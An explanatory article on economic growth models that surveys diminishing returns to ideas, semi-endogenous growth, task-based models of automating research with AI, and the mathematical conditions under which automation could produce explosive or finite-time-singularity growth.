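# Automating Research in Models of Economic Growth: Diminishing Returns to Ideas and the Conditions for Explosive Growth

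## How growth theory treats ideas and research

Growth theory studies why income per person rises over decades and centuries, and how fast. In the United States, income per person has grown about 2% a year for some 150 years, and a growth model is a small set of equations meant to explain a fact like that. In many of these models, technology comes from research, where people look for better ways to make things and what they find raises everyone's output. Economists now use the same equations to work out what would happen if machines did the research. The answer depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate, which economists were debating long before they considered AI.

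### Why more machines are not enough

Most later work starts from a model Robert Solow published in 1956. It describes an economy with workers and capital, meaning machines, buildings and vehicles. People consume most of what the economy produces and invest the rest in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out every year. Each addition of capital raises output, but by less than the one before. For example, a second computer on a desk does less for a typist than the first. In a common version of the model, a worker with eight times the capital produces only twice as much.

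That is enough to prevent saving alone from sustaining growth. Suppose that technology and population stay constant, people invest a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the capital stock wears out each year. While capital is scarce, investment exceeds wear and the stock grows. But wear rises in proportion to the stock and output rises more slowly, so the gap narrows until growth stops, when the stock equals four years' output. If people doubled the share they invest, output per worker would rise by about 41% and then stop growing.

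Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time move to a higher income path. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate. In Solow's model, growth lasts only if technology keeps improving, at a rate that is set outside the model and unaffected by anyone's actions.

### Ideas can serve everyone at once

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, explained technological change within a growth model, work that won him a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. His model relies on a difference between objects, which are rival because one person's use prevents another's, and ideas, which are nonrival. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, illustrates this with one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy. Dehydration from diarrhoea used to kill millions of children in poor countries, and water with the right proportions of minerals, salts and a little sugar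 keeps them alive. A nurse can treat only one child at a time and a sachet of salts can be used only once, but the same recipe can be used to treat every child at once.

Skills are like objects in this respect, because training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and each person's skill is lost when they die. A design can be copied for almost nothing and still be used after its designer dies.

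Romer then used the standard argument that a firm can double its output by building a second identical factory and hiring a second identical crew, without inventing the product again. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the storage it produces. If the firm had also doubled the engineering hours and got a 30-megabyte design, its two factories would produce three times the original storage. Doubling every input, including the engineering time, therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

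Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not the stock per person, because any number of people can use the same idea. Giving a million workers computers means building a million computers, while a spreadsheet program that makes them all more productive only has to be written once. A larger population with more researchers therefore makes everybody richer by adding more ideas to the stock.

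Increasing returns are also a problem under competition, because if rivals pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm would never recover what it spent on engineering. Romer's model therefore gives inventors patents, and the profits from those patents pay for the research. Although rivals cannot make the patented product, they can still read the patent and use what they learn in their own inventions, so later researchers get part of the benefit of every idea for free.

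### The idea production function

One equation, the idea production function, gives the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure through productivity, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their skill. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much discoveries increase when more people do research at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the discoveries, but if λ = 0.5, doubling the discoveries takes four times as many researchers, because many of them are pursuing the same discovery.

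The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects how much a researcher can add to it. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. For example, an engineer today gets further in a year than an equally trained engineer did a century ago, because others have solved problems in the meantime. If φ is negative, earlier discoveries make new ones harder, because people made the easy ones first. If φ is zero, past knowledge makes no difference.

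What matters for living standards is percentage growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g:

g = θ·S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and "ideas" here means proportional improvements, such as another 1% on productivity. It is easy to confuse a positive φ with a β of zero. Take φ = 0.5. Once technology has quadrupled, each researcher adds twice as much to A per year as before, so past knowledge plainly helps. But a 1% improvement is now four times as big a step, and the growth that each researcher produces has halved. Ideas in this sense get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, even if every discovery makes researchers more productive. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, admits to switching between the two notations in his own work; they describe the same equation.

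### From Romer's case to Jones's

Romer set both exponents to 1. This makes β zero, so A drops out of the growth equation, leaving g = θ·S. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate for ever, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Anything that draws more skilled people into research, such as a subsidy, therefore has a growth effect. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that theory could not settle whether research opportunities were diminishing. He chose φ = 1 because it made the algebra easier and because he saw no sign of this in recent history.

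If g = θ·S, growth should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers. Jones (1995) tested this prediction in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million about four decades later. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Yet total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not account for, grew no faster in the United States or Germany at the end of the period than at the start, and its growth slowed in France and Japan. US income per person also grew steadily over a longer period. A constant growth rate fitted to data from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 would have overestimated income per person in 1987 by only about 5%.

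Research staff grew strongly in all four countries and in total, so the pattern holds even if a single country is the wrong unit because ideas cross borders. Jones grants that something else might have pulled growth down by just enough to hide the effect of the added researchers, but he finds it hard to think what could offset an exponential increase. His 95% confidence interval for the change in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so growth may have risen. Even a rise that large would only about double the growth rate, while the number of US researchers grew fivefold within roughly the later period alone. Other economists have kept φ = 1 for each product and supposed that researchers spread out over ever more products. Only closer historical measurement can test this rival explanation.

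In the same year, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) modified Romer's model to fit this evidence by letting φ fall below 1. The change also has a theoretical justification. Jones pointed out in 2019 that with φ = 1, a model economy grows forever even if ideas are rival goods, like machines, so growth does not depend on ideas being nonrival. When φ is below 1, growth in the total stock of ideas raises income per person only because ideas are nonrival and everyone shares the stock.

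### The balanced growth rate

On a balanced growth path technology, capital and output each grow at a constant rate. To find the rate for technology, look again at g = θ·S^λ / A^β. For g to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, then S^λ grows at λ·n. If technology grows at rate g, then A^β grows at β·g. Setting the two equal gives

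g = λ·n / β

An economy off this path gradually returns to it. If technology grows faster than λ·n/β, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up.

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. It also determines how the level of technology responds to research effort. Along a balanced growth path, A is proportional to S^r, so 1% more research effort means about r% more technology in the long run.

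Growth of this kind is semi-endogenous, meaning that it comes from research that people inside the model carry out but lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing. θ does not appear in the formula, so a tool that made every researcher 50% more productive, once, would have only a level effect. The same is true of moving a larger share of the population into research, since the share cannot exceed 100%, and of longer schooling, since lives are finite. Jones concludes that only population growth keeps n above zero in the long run. The relevant population is that of all the countries whose researchers share ideas, so Luxembourg's growth, for example, does not depend on its own inventions alone.

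Level effects can nevertheless account for most growth over a lifetime. By Jones's rough accounting, population growth contributed only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since 1950. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 and schooling 0.5, and the rest came from a better allocation of talent and from more people in work. On this view, most of the growth that living Americans have seen came from level effects that will run out.

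The formula holds only if β stays constant, and Jones sees no obvious reason why it should. Ideas might be easy to find for a while and then hard, much as a diamond mine has rich veins among poor ones. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) found that in a model where knowledge also goes out of date, a strongly negative φ can make the economy swing between periods of high and low innovation without ever settling on its balanced path. They present the parameter values behind their more complex dynamics as a theoretical stress test and do not claim that any real economy has them.

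### Two worked examples

With β = 3.1, an estimate from US productivity data, and λ = 1, r is about 0.32. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows at 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year.

If research effort stops growing but every researcher keeps working, each discovery still makes the next one a little harder. The growth rate then falls according to g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), where g₀ is the starting rate and t is the number of years. Since β·g₀ is 0.04 here, the growth rate halves after 25 years and halves again after another 50. Technology keeps improving, but after a century it is about 1.7 times its starting level, compared with 3.6 times if effort had kept growing.

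Suppose instead that research effort doubles overnight and then resumes its growth of 4% a year. The growth rate of technology also doubles, to about 2.6%. Researchers then reach the harder ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back towards 1.3%, losing half of its increase in the first ten years. In the long run, technology remains higher than on its old path by a factor of 2^(1/3.1), or about 25%.

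| Years after the change | Growth rate if effort stops growing | Growth rate if effort doubles once | Lead in technology from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29% | 2.58% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 1.94% | 10% |
| 25 | 0.65% | 1.58% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.43% | 1.38% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 1.30% | 25% |

In Romer's setting, where φ = 1, the effect is very different. If a constant research staff produces the same 1.3% growth a year, doubling the staff would permanently raise growth to 2.6% a year. After a century, the level of technology would be 3.6 times as high as without the doubling, and the gap would still be widening.

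In Jones's setting, the boost lasts longer when β is smaller. Jones takes an economy that is growing at 2% when its long-run rate is 1%, and calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway back to the long-run rate. It takes 14 years with β = 3 and 203 years with β = 0.2, the value he reports for computer chips. In the 203-year case, nobody living through the boost could tell it from a permanent rise in growth.

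### When one input can replace another

In the models so far, research effort is a single quantity, the number of researchers. Once machines do part of the work, the result depends on how well one input can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use more of it relative to the other, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises.

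When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements. Drivers hardly buy more tyres when tyres get cheaper, for example, because extra tyres are no use without a car. When it is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas form), spending shares stay constant. A family that always spends a tenth of its budget on restaurant meals will eat out twice as often if prices halve. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If the price of margarine halves, many households will switch to it almost entirely from butter.

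Suppose a product needs two equally important inputs, and the supply of one rises 100-fold while the other stays fixed. In the standard formula, output rises about 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 10-fold if σ is 1 and 30-fold if σ is 2. With σ at 0.5, even an infinite supply of the first input could at most double output, because the fixed input becomes a bottleneck. There is no such ceiling when σ is 1 or more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe production with an elasticity σ below 1 as a chain with weak links, in which the tasks that improve slowly limit the total.

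According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole is no higher than 1 today. Solow's result depends on this condition, because as machines accumulate and workers do not, the scarcity of workers holds output back. If machines could replace workers perfectly, the diminishing returns to capital would disappear. Machines would build more machines, and saving alone could sustain growth even if technology never improved.

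### Where research effort comes from

The balanced growth formula treats n, the growth rate of research effort, as given. This is reasonable for human researchers, because population grows in proportion to its own size, a process Jones likens to cell division, and not in response to higher output. A richer country can pay for more laboratories and doctorates, but it eventually runs short of people to fill them.

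Some research inputs already respond to output. In the model of Le Van and colleagues, a fixed share of output goes into research spending, so better technology raises output, which funds more research. Researchers are still human, though, and long-run growth still depends on population growth.

Trammell and Korinek note that capital accumulates with output, whereas labour does not. If machines can do the research, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and those machines improve technology further. Growth in research effort, which was supposed to explain growth in technology, now also depends on it. Each round of discovery still leaves harder problems to solve, so the feedback could raise the level of technology once, raise its growth rate permanently, or make growth accelerate without limit.

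## What happens when some research tasks are automated

Machines took over parts of research long before AI. Computers solve equations that people used to work out by hand, and sequencers read genomes. Aghion and colleagues model this by treating research as a set of many tasks, with machines doing a share f of them. A rise in f can give a one-time gain or a lasting increase in growth, depending mainly on how well one task can substitute for another (σ) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β).

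### Replacing labour one task at a time

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) studied inventions that save labour but need more capital. In his model, only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens the productivity gap between countries.

Aghion and colleagues use a simplified version. Making a good takes many tasks, and people can do all of them. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, one unit of capital can do the work of one worker. If σ is 1, output equals A·K^f·L^(1−f), where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that are automated. If technology grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − f). It grows faster than technology because some of the extra output becomes new machines, which produce more output. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising f from a third to a half increases growth in output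 per worker from 1.5% to 2% a year.

Automation has been going on for two centuries, and in this model it should have raised both the growth rate and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. But both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, which would keep f constant. Aghion and colleagues explored a different explanation, based on an observation by the economist William Baumol.

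### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol pointed out in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. When farming becomes more productive, food gets cheaper, but people don't eat much more of it. They spend the savings on other things, including services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly. The slow sectors therefore make up more and more of the economy and hold back its growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

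Aghion and colleagues get this effect by setting σ below 1, which makes tasks complements. Automation then has two opposing effects on capital's share of income. Machines do more tasks, which raises the share, but the goods they make become cheaper, which lowers it. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital receives only about a third of income and the economy grows at a steady rate. Workers keep the other two thirds, even though their share of tasks shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and labour is scarce. This result holds only if automation is not too fast relative to investment. Otherwise there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, which can also happen in research.

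### More researchers on each remaining task

In the research version of the model, people make the goods and both people and machines do research. Technology grows according to dA/dt = A^φ·E, where E is effective research, the combined result of all the research tasks. This is the idea production function with λ set to 1. The S researchers spread themselves evenly over the tasks that machines cannot do, and the capital K is spread evenly over the others. When σ is 0.5,

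1/E = f²/K + (1 − f)²/S

The formula is easiest to understand for a project whose steps are done one after another, so that its duration is the sum of the time each step takes. Suppose machines do half of the steps, and capital is so abundant that these steps take almost no time. This halves the project's duration. The researchers who used to do those steps now help with the others, so each remaining step has twice as many people and takes half as long. The project now takes a quarter of the original time, so effective research has risen fourfold with the same number of researchers.

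More generally, with abundant capital, effective research is S/(1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)), so automation acts like an increase in the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek add that automation also makes capital scarcer in a sense, because the same machines have to cover more tasks. Automating another task raises effective research only if there is more capital per automated task than researchers per remaining task. If these ratios are equal when half of the tasks are automated, effective research is only twice what it was without machines.

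The gain also depends heavily on σ. With half of the tasks automated and capital abundant, effective research rises 2.5-fold if σ is 0.25, fourfold if it is 0.5, and 16-fold if it is 0.75.

### A single rise in the automated share

Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks at once and automation then stops. If σ is below 1, researchers remain the bottleneck. Effective research is higher by a constant factor, but afterwards it grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so the long-run growth rate is still n/β, where n is the growth rate of research labour.

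In the earlier example, β was 3.1 and research effort grew 4% a year. If σ is 0.5 and capital is abundant, automating half of the tasks raises the growth rate of technology from 1.3% to 5.2%. As with the doubling of research effort, the boost fades. Growth falls to 1.8% after 25 years and returns to 1.3% in the long run. The lasting result is a level effect, with technology about 56% higher than it would otherwise have been. This figure is the fourfold increase in research raised to the power r, which is about 0.32. In Romer's case, where φ is 1, the growth rate would stay four times as high permanently.

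If σ is exactly 1, the same event has a growth effect even when φ is below 1. Effective research is then proportional to K^f·S^(1−f), so capital never stops mattering, and the feedback from output to research machines permanently raises growth. If population and research labour both grow at rate n, capital grows at g + n and effective research at f·g + n. On a balanced growth path this must equal β·g, which gives

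g = n/(β − f)

With β = 0.5 and n = 1%, raising the automated share of tasks, f, from 0 to 0.25 doubles long-run growth from 2% to 4%. With β = 3.1, even automating half of the tasks raises growth only from 0.32% to 0.38%. The formula holds only when f is smaller than β. Otherwise, the model has no balanced growth path, and growth can accelerate without full automation.

If σ is above 1, capital can make up for a lack of researchers. As machines accumulate, they come to do nearly all the effective research, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes "under fairly general conditions" without any further automation. One of those conditions is that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that growth is explosive only if β is smaller than λ, which is 1 here. With β = 3.1, growth would settle at n/(β − 1), or about 0.48% a year if n is 1%.

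Aghion and colleagues treat σ below 1 as the natural case, partly because a higher value would make researchers unnecessary. Laboratories have long used machines, and growth has not exploded.

### Automation that continues year after year

Automation may also go on indefinitely. Suppose that each year machines take over a share q of the tasks that people still do, and that σ is below 1. The remaining share, 1 − f, then shrinks at rate q and researchers crowd onto ever fewer tasks, so effective research per researcher grows at q/(1 − σ). If research labour itself grows at g_S, long-run growth is

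g = (g_S + q/(1 − σ))/β

If β = 0.5, g_S = 1% and σ = 0.5, technology grows 2% a year without automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth rises to (1% + 2%)/0.5 = 6% a year. After a century, people still do about 37% of the original tasks, and each researcher achieves more than seven times as much as before.

In Charles Jones's model, only population growth could sustain long-run growth. Here automation can take its place. With a constant number of researchers, technology in this example would still grow 4% a year. Steady automation therefore has a growth effect, even though each step has only a level effect, much as a series of one-time pay rises keeps a worker's income growing.

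Aghion and colleagues assume that q stays constant, but say that economists know too little about how automation happens to model it properly. The remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the earlier ones, and new tools can also create new work for people. Trammell and Korinek warn that anyone who extrapolates from a fixed list of tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is.

### When capital becomes the scarce input

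The growth formula also assumes that the automated tasks never hold research back, which requires capital to grow faster than effective research labour.

Capital grows as fast as total output, at g + n. If research labour grows with the population, effective research labour grows at n + q/(1 − σ). The condition is therefore g > q/(1 − σ). This always holds when β is 1 or less and the population is growing. When β is larger, technology responds weakly to research, so output and investment also grow slowly, and there may not be enough machines to do all the tasks they can do.

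The table below keeps the earlier values (population and research labour growing 1% a year, q = 1%, σ = 0.5) and changes only β. Effective research labour grows 3% a year in every row, and the formula is valid only where capital would grow faster than that.

| β | Growth without automation | Growth according to the formula | Capital growth this would imply | Actual long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
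| 0.5 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 3.1 | 0.32% | 0.97% | 1.97% | 0.48% |

In the last two rows, capital is the scarce input. Researchers are then useful even on tasks that machines could do, and at the margin a machine and a person are interchangeable. Effective research grows only as fast as capital, so β·g = g + n and the growth rate is n/(β − 1), whatever the value of q. Trammell and Korinek derive the same growth rate for research done entirely by capital. For β = 3 and λ = 1, automation raises long-run growth from a third of population growth to a half. With β = 3.1, raising the automation rate above about 0.24% of the remaining tasks a year does not increase long-run growth further.

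Since 3.1 is an estimate for the US economy, the 6% example is far too optimistic for the US. But the model assumes that a unit of research capital always does the same amount of work, whereas computer chips have improved quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing capacity of the stock of Nvidia's AI chips doubled about every ten months over six years. If this continued, computing power would not be scarce for long, though research also needs laboratories and other equipment.

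### Bottlenecks inside a research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who wrote the task model with Aghion and Charles Jones, also allows for the machines to improve. His model covers a single laboratory or field with a fixed budget. He calculates how much faster that laboratory or field makes progress per dollar when AI does more tasks or does them better.

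In data from the US and other rich countries, about two thirds of research spending goes on labour. In his main example, Benjamin Jones therefore assigns the other third to machines, assumes that they do half of the tasks, and sets σ to 0.5. The table shows how much faster progress would be at first.

| Change in what machines can do | Speed of progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
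| The same, but only for the half of those tasks that AI can do | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks, but are no more productive than today's | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive machines take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| Infinitely productive machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The first result, a 2.25-fold increase in research output, may look small when productivity in the machine tasks is infinite. Once those tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and hire 1.5 times as many. Each person also gets 1.5 times as much done, because nobody has to wait for the machine tasks, so total output rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. More intelligence in the machine tasks would then add nothing, because people do all the tasks that still take time.

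Having AI take over more tasks speeds up research much more than making it better at the tasks it already does. To make progress ten times as fast, AI must take over about half of the tasks that people do now, however capable it is. If it took over 60% of them, it would have to raise the average productivity of research machines about a hundredfold to reach that speed, and at 80%, about tenfold. Benjamin Jones therefore expects large differences between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so a very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments would limit the gains.

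These figures depend on σ being about 0.5. The best evidence for this is a 2019 study of several hundred scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated σ to be below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and it is an open question whether the contributions of people and machines combine in the same way.

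Benjamin Jones also argues from experience. His computer can invert a matrix in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes are also vastly better than the human eye. These examples suggest bottlenecks but cannot show how strong they are, since progress might also have stayed slow because the remaining problems were harder.

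The speeds in the table are initial speeds, which fall as ideas get harder to find. If a whole economy with r = 0.32 made its research 225 times as effective, and research budgets otherwise stayed on their old path, technology would end up about 5.7 times as high. This enormous gain would still be a level effect, with no permanent increase in the growth rate. It would also require progress in nearly all fields, because bottlenecks can arise between industries as well as within a laboratory.

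### How automation could slow discovery

In the models above, automation at worst has no effect, but in some others it can do harm, usually because it gives people less reason to do research.

One such reason is that faster innovation makes each invention less profitable. In models of creative destruction, each new product replaces the previous one, so an inventor earns monopoly profits only until the next invention arrives. According to Trammell and Korinek, many such models already assume that capital is the only input to research, and growth still doesn't explode in them. Firms will not pay for inventions that rivals replace almost at once, even when research inputs are plentiful.

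Aghion and colleagues apply this idea to AI in an appendix. In their model, each innovation has two stages. First, a new general technology appears, and AI affects how quickly this happens. Human researchers then develop a product that uses it. An inventor's profits are safe until the next general technology appears, because nobody can start work on a replacement before then. As AI speeds up the first stage, this safe period gets shorter and fewer people go into research. They conclude that if the first stage becomes instantaneous, human research and economic growth both fall to zero.

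However, this does not follow from the appendix's equations. When the first stage takes no time, they reduce to those of an ordinary model with a single, human stage, in which people still do research and the economy still grows. Replacing a product still takes human work, so if nobody did research, the latest inventor would keep the monopoly forever, and it would become profitable to start research again. Growth can still end up lower than it was with a slower first stage, for example if research was already barely profitable, but it does not stop.

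The result depends on the assumption that only people can do the second stage. Aghion and colleagues note that if machines could do it too, growth could again become explosive.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models which projects firms choose when every innovation combines two existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields, such as physics and finance, is less likely to succeed but brings a larger advance when it does. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so one would expect firms to attempt more distant combinations.

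As AI automates more research tasks, firms at first choose more ambitious projects, which combine more distant ideas. But a distant combination opens up a new field, in which rivals can soon find something better. As AI makes these rivals faster, firms have less time to profit from an ambitious project, and beyond some point they return to safer ones. In the main simulation, this happens when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Growth still keeps rising, because innovations become more frequent as they become smaller. Growth peaks and then falls only with other parameter values, which make distant ideas more valuable and let more rivals enter. The peak then comes at about 70% automation.

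In the model, automation can make firms less ambitious only under the assumption that distant innovations create more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones do. The parameter values are illustrative, so the 70% is not a forecast. Evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5%. But Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

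*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI leaves out when it condenses existing knowledge for human researchers, who use the result to find new ideas. In the paper's model, researchers need enough knowledge to build on but are overwhelmed by too much. Better AI passes on a smaller part of the total, which helps people who have too much to read but can also remove something useful. For example, grooves that engineers designed for space shuttle runways later made motorways safer in the rain, but a tool built for road engineers might have filtered out information about them.

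In a middle range, which Mi and colleagues call the AI trap, researchers could still use more knowledge, but faster progress in AI leaves them with less. Each researcher then finds fewer new ideas. This does not reduce long-run growth, because more people go into research, which makes up for the loss.

Long-run growth in this model always rises with the speed of AI progress. It equals m/ν, where m is the rate at which AI improves and ν (nu) measures how strongly better technology adds to the stock of knowledge. This follows from the assumption that the knowledge reaching researchers equals the total stock divided by the level of AI. That amount must stay constant on a balanced growth path, so the stock has to grow at the same rate as AI improves. The trap also depends on the assumptions that AI cannot tell which discarded knowledge will turn out to be useful and that only people can have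 new ideas.

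## When automation makes growth accelerate without limit

In the earlier example with σ at 1 in research, β at 0.5 and population growth of 1% a year, automating a quarter of research tasks raised long-run growth to 4% a year. The same formula, n/(β − f), gives 10% if machines do 40% of the tasks and 100% if they do 49%. At 50% the denominator is zero, and above 50% growth keeps accelerating.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on every date. An economy might grow 5% a year, later 50% and later still 500%, but its output would always be finite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Aghion and colleagues think that the writer Vernor Vinge had a Type II explosion in mind when he predicted "the singularity",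 while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it around 2045, seems to mean Type I.

They give four examples of how automation could produce an explosion.

### Machines that build machines

In the first example, machines do every task in making goods, including making more machines. Output is then A·K. Capital no longer runs short of workers, so each unit of it produces A units of output a year however much of it there is. If people invest a share s of output, a share δ of the capital wears out each year and technology improves at a constant rate g, output grows at

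g + s·A − δ

In the earlier example of Solow's model, where s was 0.2 and δ was 0.05, capital settled at four years' output, which corresponds to A = 0.25. Suppose machines took over every task at that point and technology improved by 2% a year. Output would at first grow 2% a year, because investment would only just replace the capital that wore out. But technology doubles every 35 years, and so does the number of new machines that each machine can build in a year. The result would be a Type I explosion, with growth reaching 7% after 35 years, 17% after 70 and 37% after 105.

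Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a review for the evaluation project The Unjournal, pointed out that the growth rate of output still rises without bound if a constant number of human researchers face ever harder problems, so that technology improves more and more slowly but never stops improving. In that case, the growth rate rises very slowly. With β = 3.1 and the other numbers unchanged, it would be about 3.4% after 50 years and 5% after 120.

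### Machines that do the research

In the second example, people make the goods and machines do all the research, so that dA/dt = K·A^φ. Capital grows with output and output grows with technology, so K is roughly proportional to A. Replacing K with A leaves a single equation:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+x)

Here c is a constant and x equals φ, or 1 − β. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = c·A^x. If x is positive, growth speeds up as technology improves. Whenever A rises by 1%, g rises by x%, so the growth rate itself grows at the rate x·g. It follows that 1/g falls by exactly x every year. It starts at 1/g₀, where g₀ is initial growth, and reaches zero after

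t* = 1/(x·g₀)

years, when growth becomes infinite. Before that date, growth is g₀/(1 − x·g₀·t). This is the earlier formula for fading growth, g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t), with the sign reversed.

With x = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, the date is 100 years away. The table shows the path.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Technology (now = 1) | Technology if growth stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
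| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 | 4.5 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.2 |

The growth rate takes the first half of the century to double, and most of its increase comes in the last ten years. If technology were already growing at a continuously compounded rate of 110% a year, which would triple it annually, growth would become infinite in less than two years.

Treating capital as proportional to output makes the explosion look somewhat faster than it is. Machines take time to build, so capital falls behind output as growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate of technology still rises at least in proportion to A^(x/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion. The explosion also requires x to be positive, which is much harder to satisfy. This is the earlier condition that β be below 1, and the US estimate of β is 3.1.

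### When people still do part of the work

The third example sets σ to 1 in both sectors and does not require full automation in either. Output is A^τ·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is the automated share of tasks in making goods and τ (tau) measures how strongly technology raises output. Capital enters research with the exponent f, and the numbers of workers and researchers are constant.

Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation of the condition for an explosion. If capital is proportional to output, then K is proportional to A^τ·K^α. Collecting the K terms on one side makes K proportional to A^(τ/(1−α)). The growth rate of technology is proportional to K^f/A^β, and replacing K gives

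g ∝ A^(τ·f/(1−α) − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if the exponent is positive, which is the same as

τ·f / ((1 − α)·β) > 1

The left-hand side measures the strength of a feedback loop. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, people invest part of the increase, and capital ends up τ/(1 − α) percent higher. Each extra 1% of capital, used in research, eventually raises technology by f/β percent. The product of these two numbers is the further percentage gain in technology from the first 1%. If the product is 0.5, the first gain leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, and technology ends up 2% higher. If the product is 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before and the total has no limit.

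The next table gives the share of research tasks that machines must do for growth to explode, if τ is 1.

| Automated share of goods tasks (α) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 33% | 67% | impossible |
| Half | 25% | 50% | impossible |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 62% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 5% | 16% |

Capital earns about a third of income today, as in the first row. With β = 3.1, fully automating research would produce explosive growth only if machines also did more than about 68% of the work of making goods.

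An explosion can also be far off even after the economy crosses the threshold. If machines do 80% of goods tasks and 70% of research tasks, and β is 3.1, the exponent in the growth equation is 0.4. If growth starts at 2% a year, output would then take at least 125 years to become infinite.

As α approaches 100%, the share of research tasks that must be automated falls towards zero for any β. Trammell concluded that full automation of both goods and research always leads to a Type II explosion, and wrote that this "could have been the paper's headline result". This happens because machines that build machines multiply exponentially even when technology stands still. If they also do research, research effort grows exponentially too, which is enough to keep technology growing for any constant β. Better technology then makes the machines multiply faster. Aghion and colleagues replied that they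 agreed with all the points in the review.

Their condition for partial automation was correct, but the last step of the published proof was wrong. Philip Trammell noticed the error and supplied a valid proof. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he always suspected there was a cleaner argument and had long thought of the problem as an excellent test for AI models. In December 2025 he gave it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a proof that he calls elegant and posted on his website.

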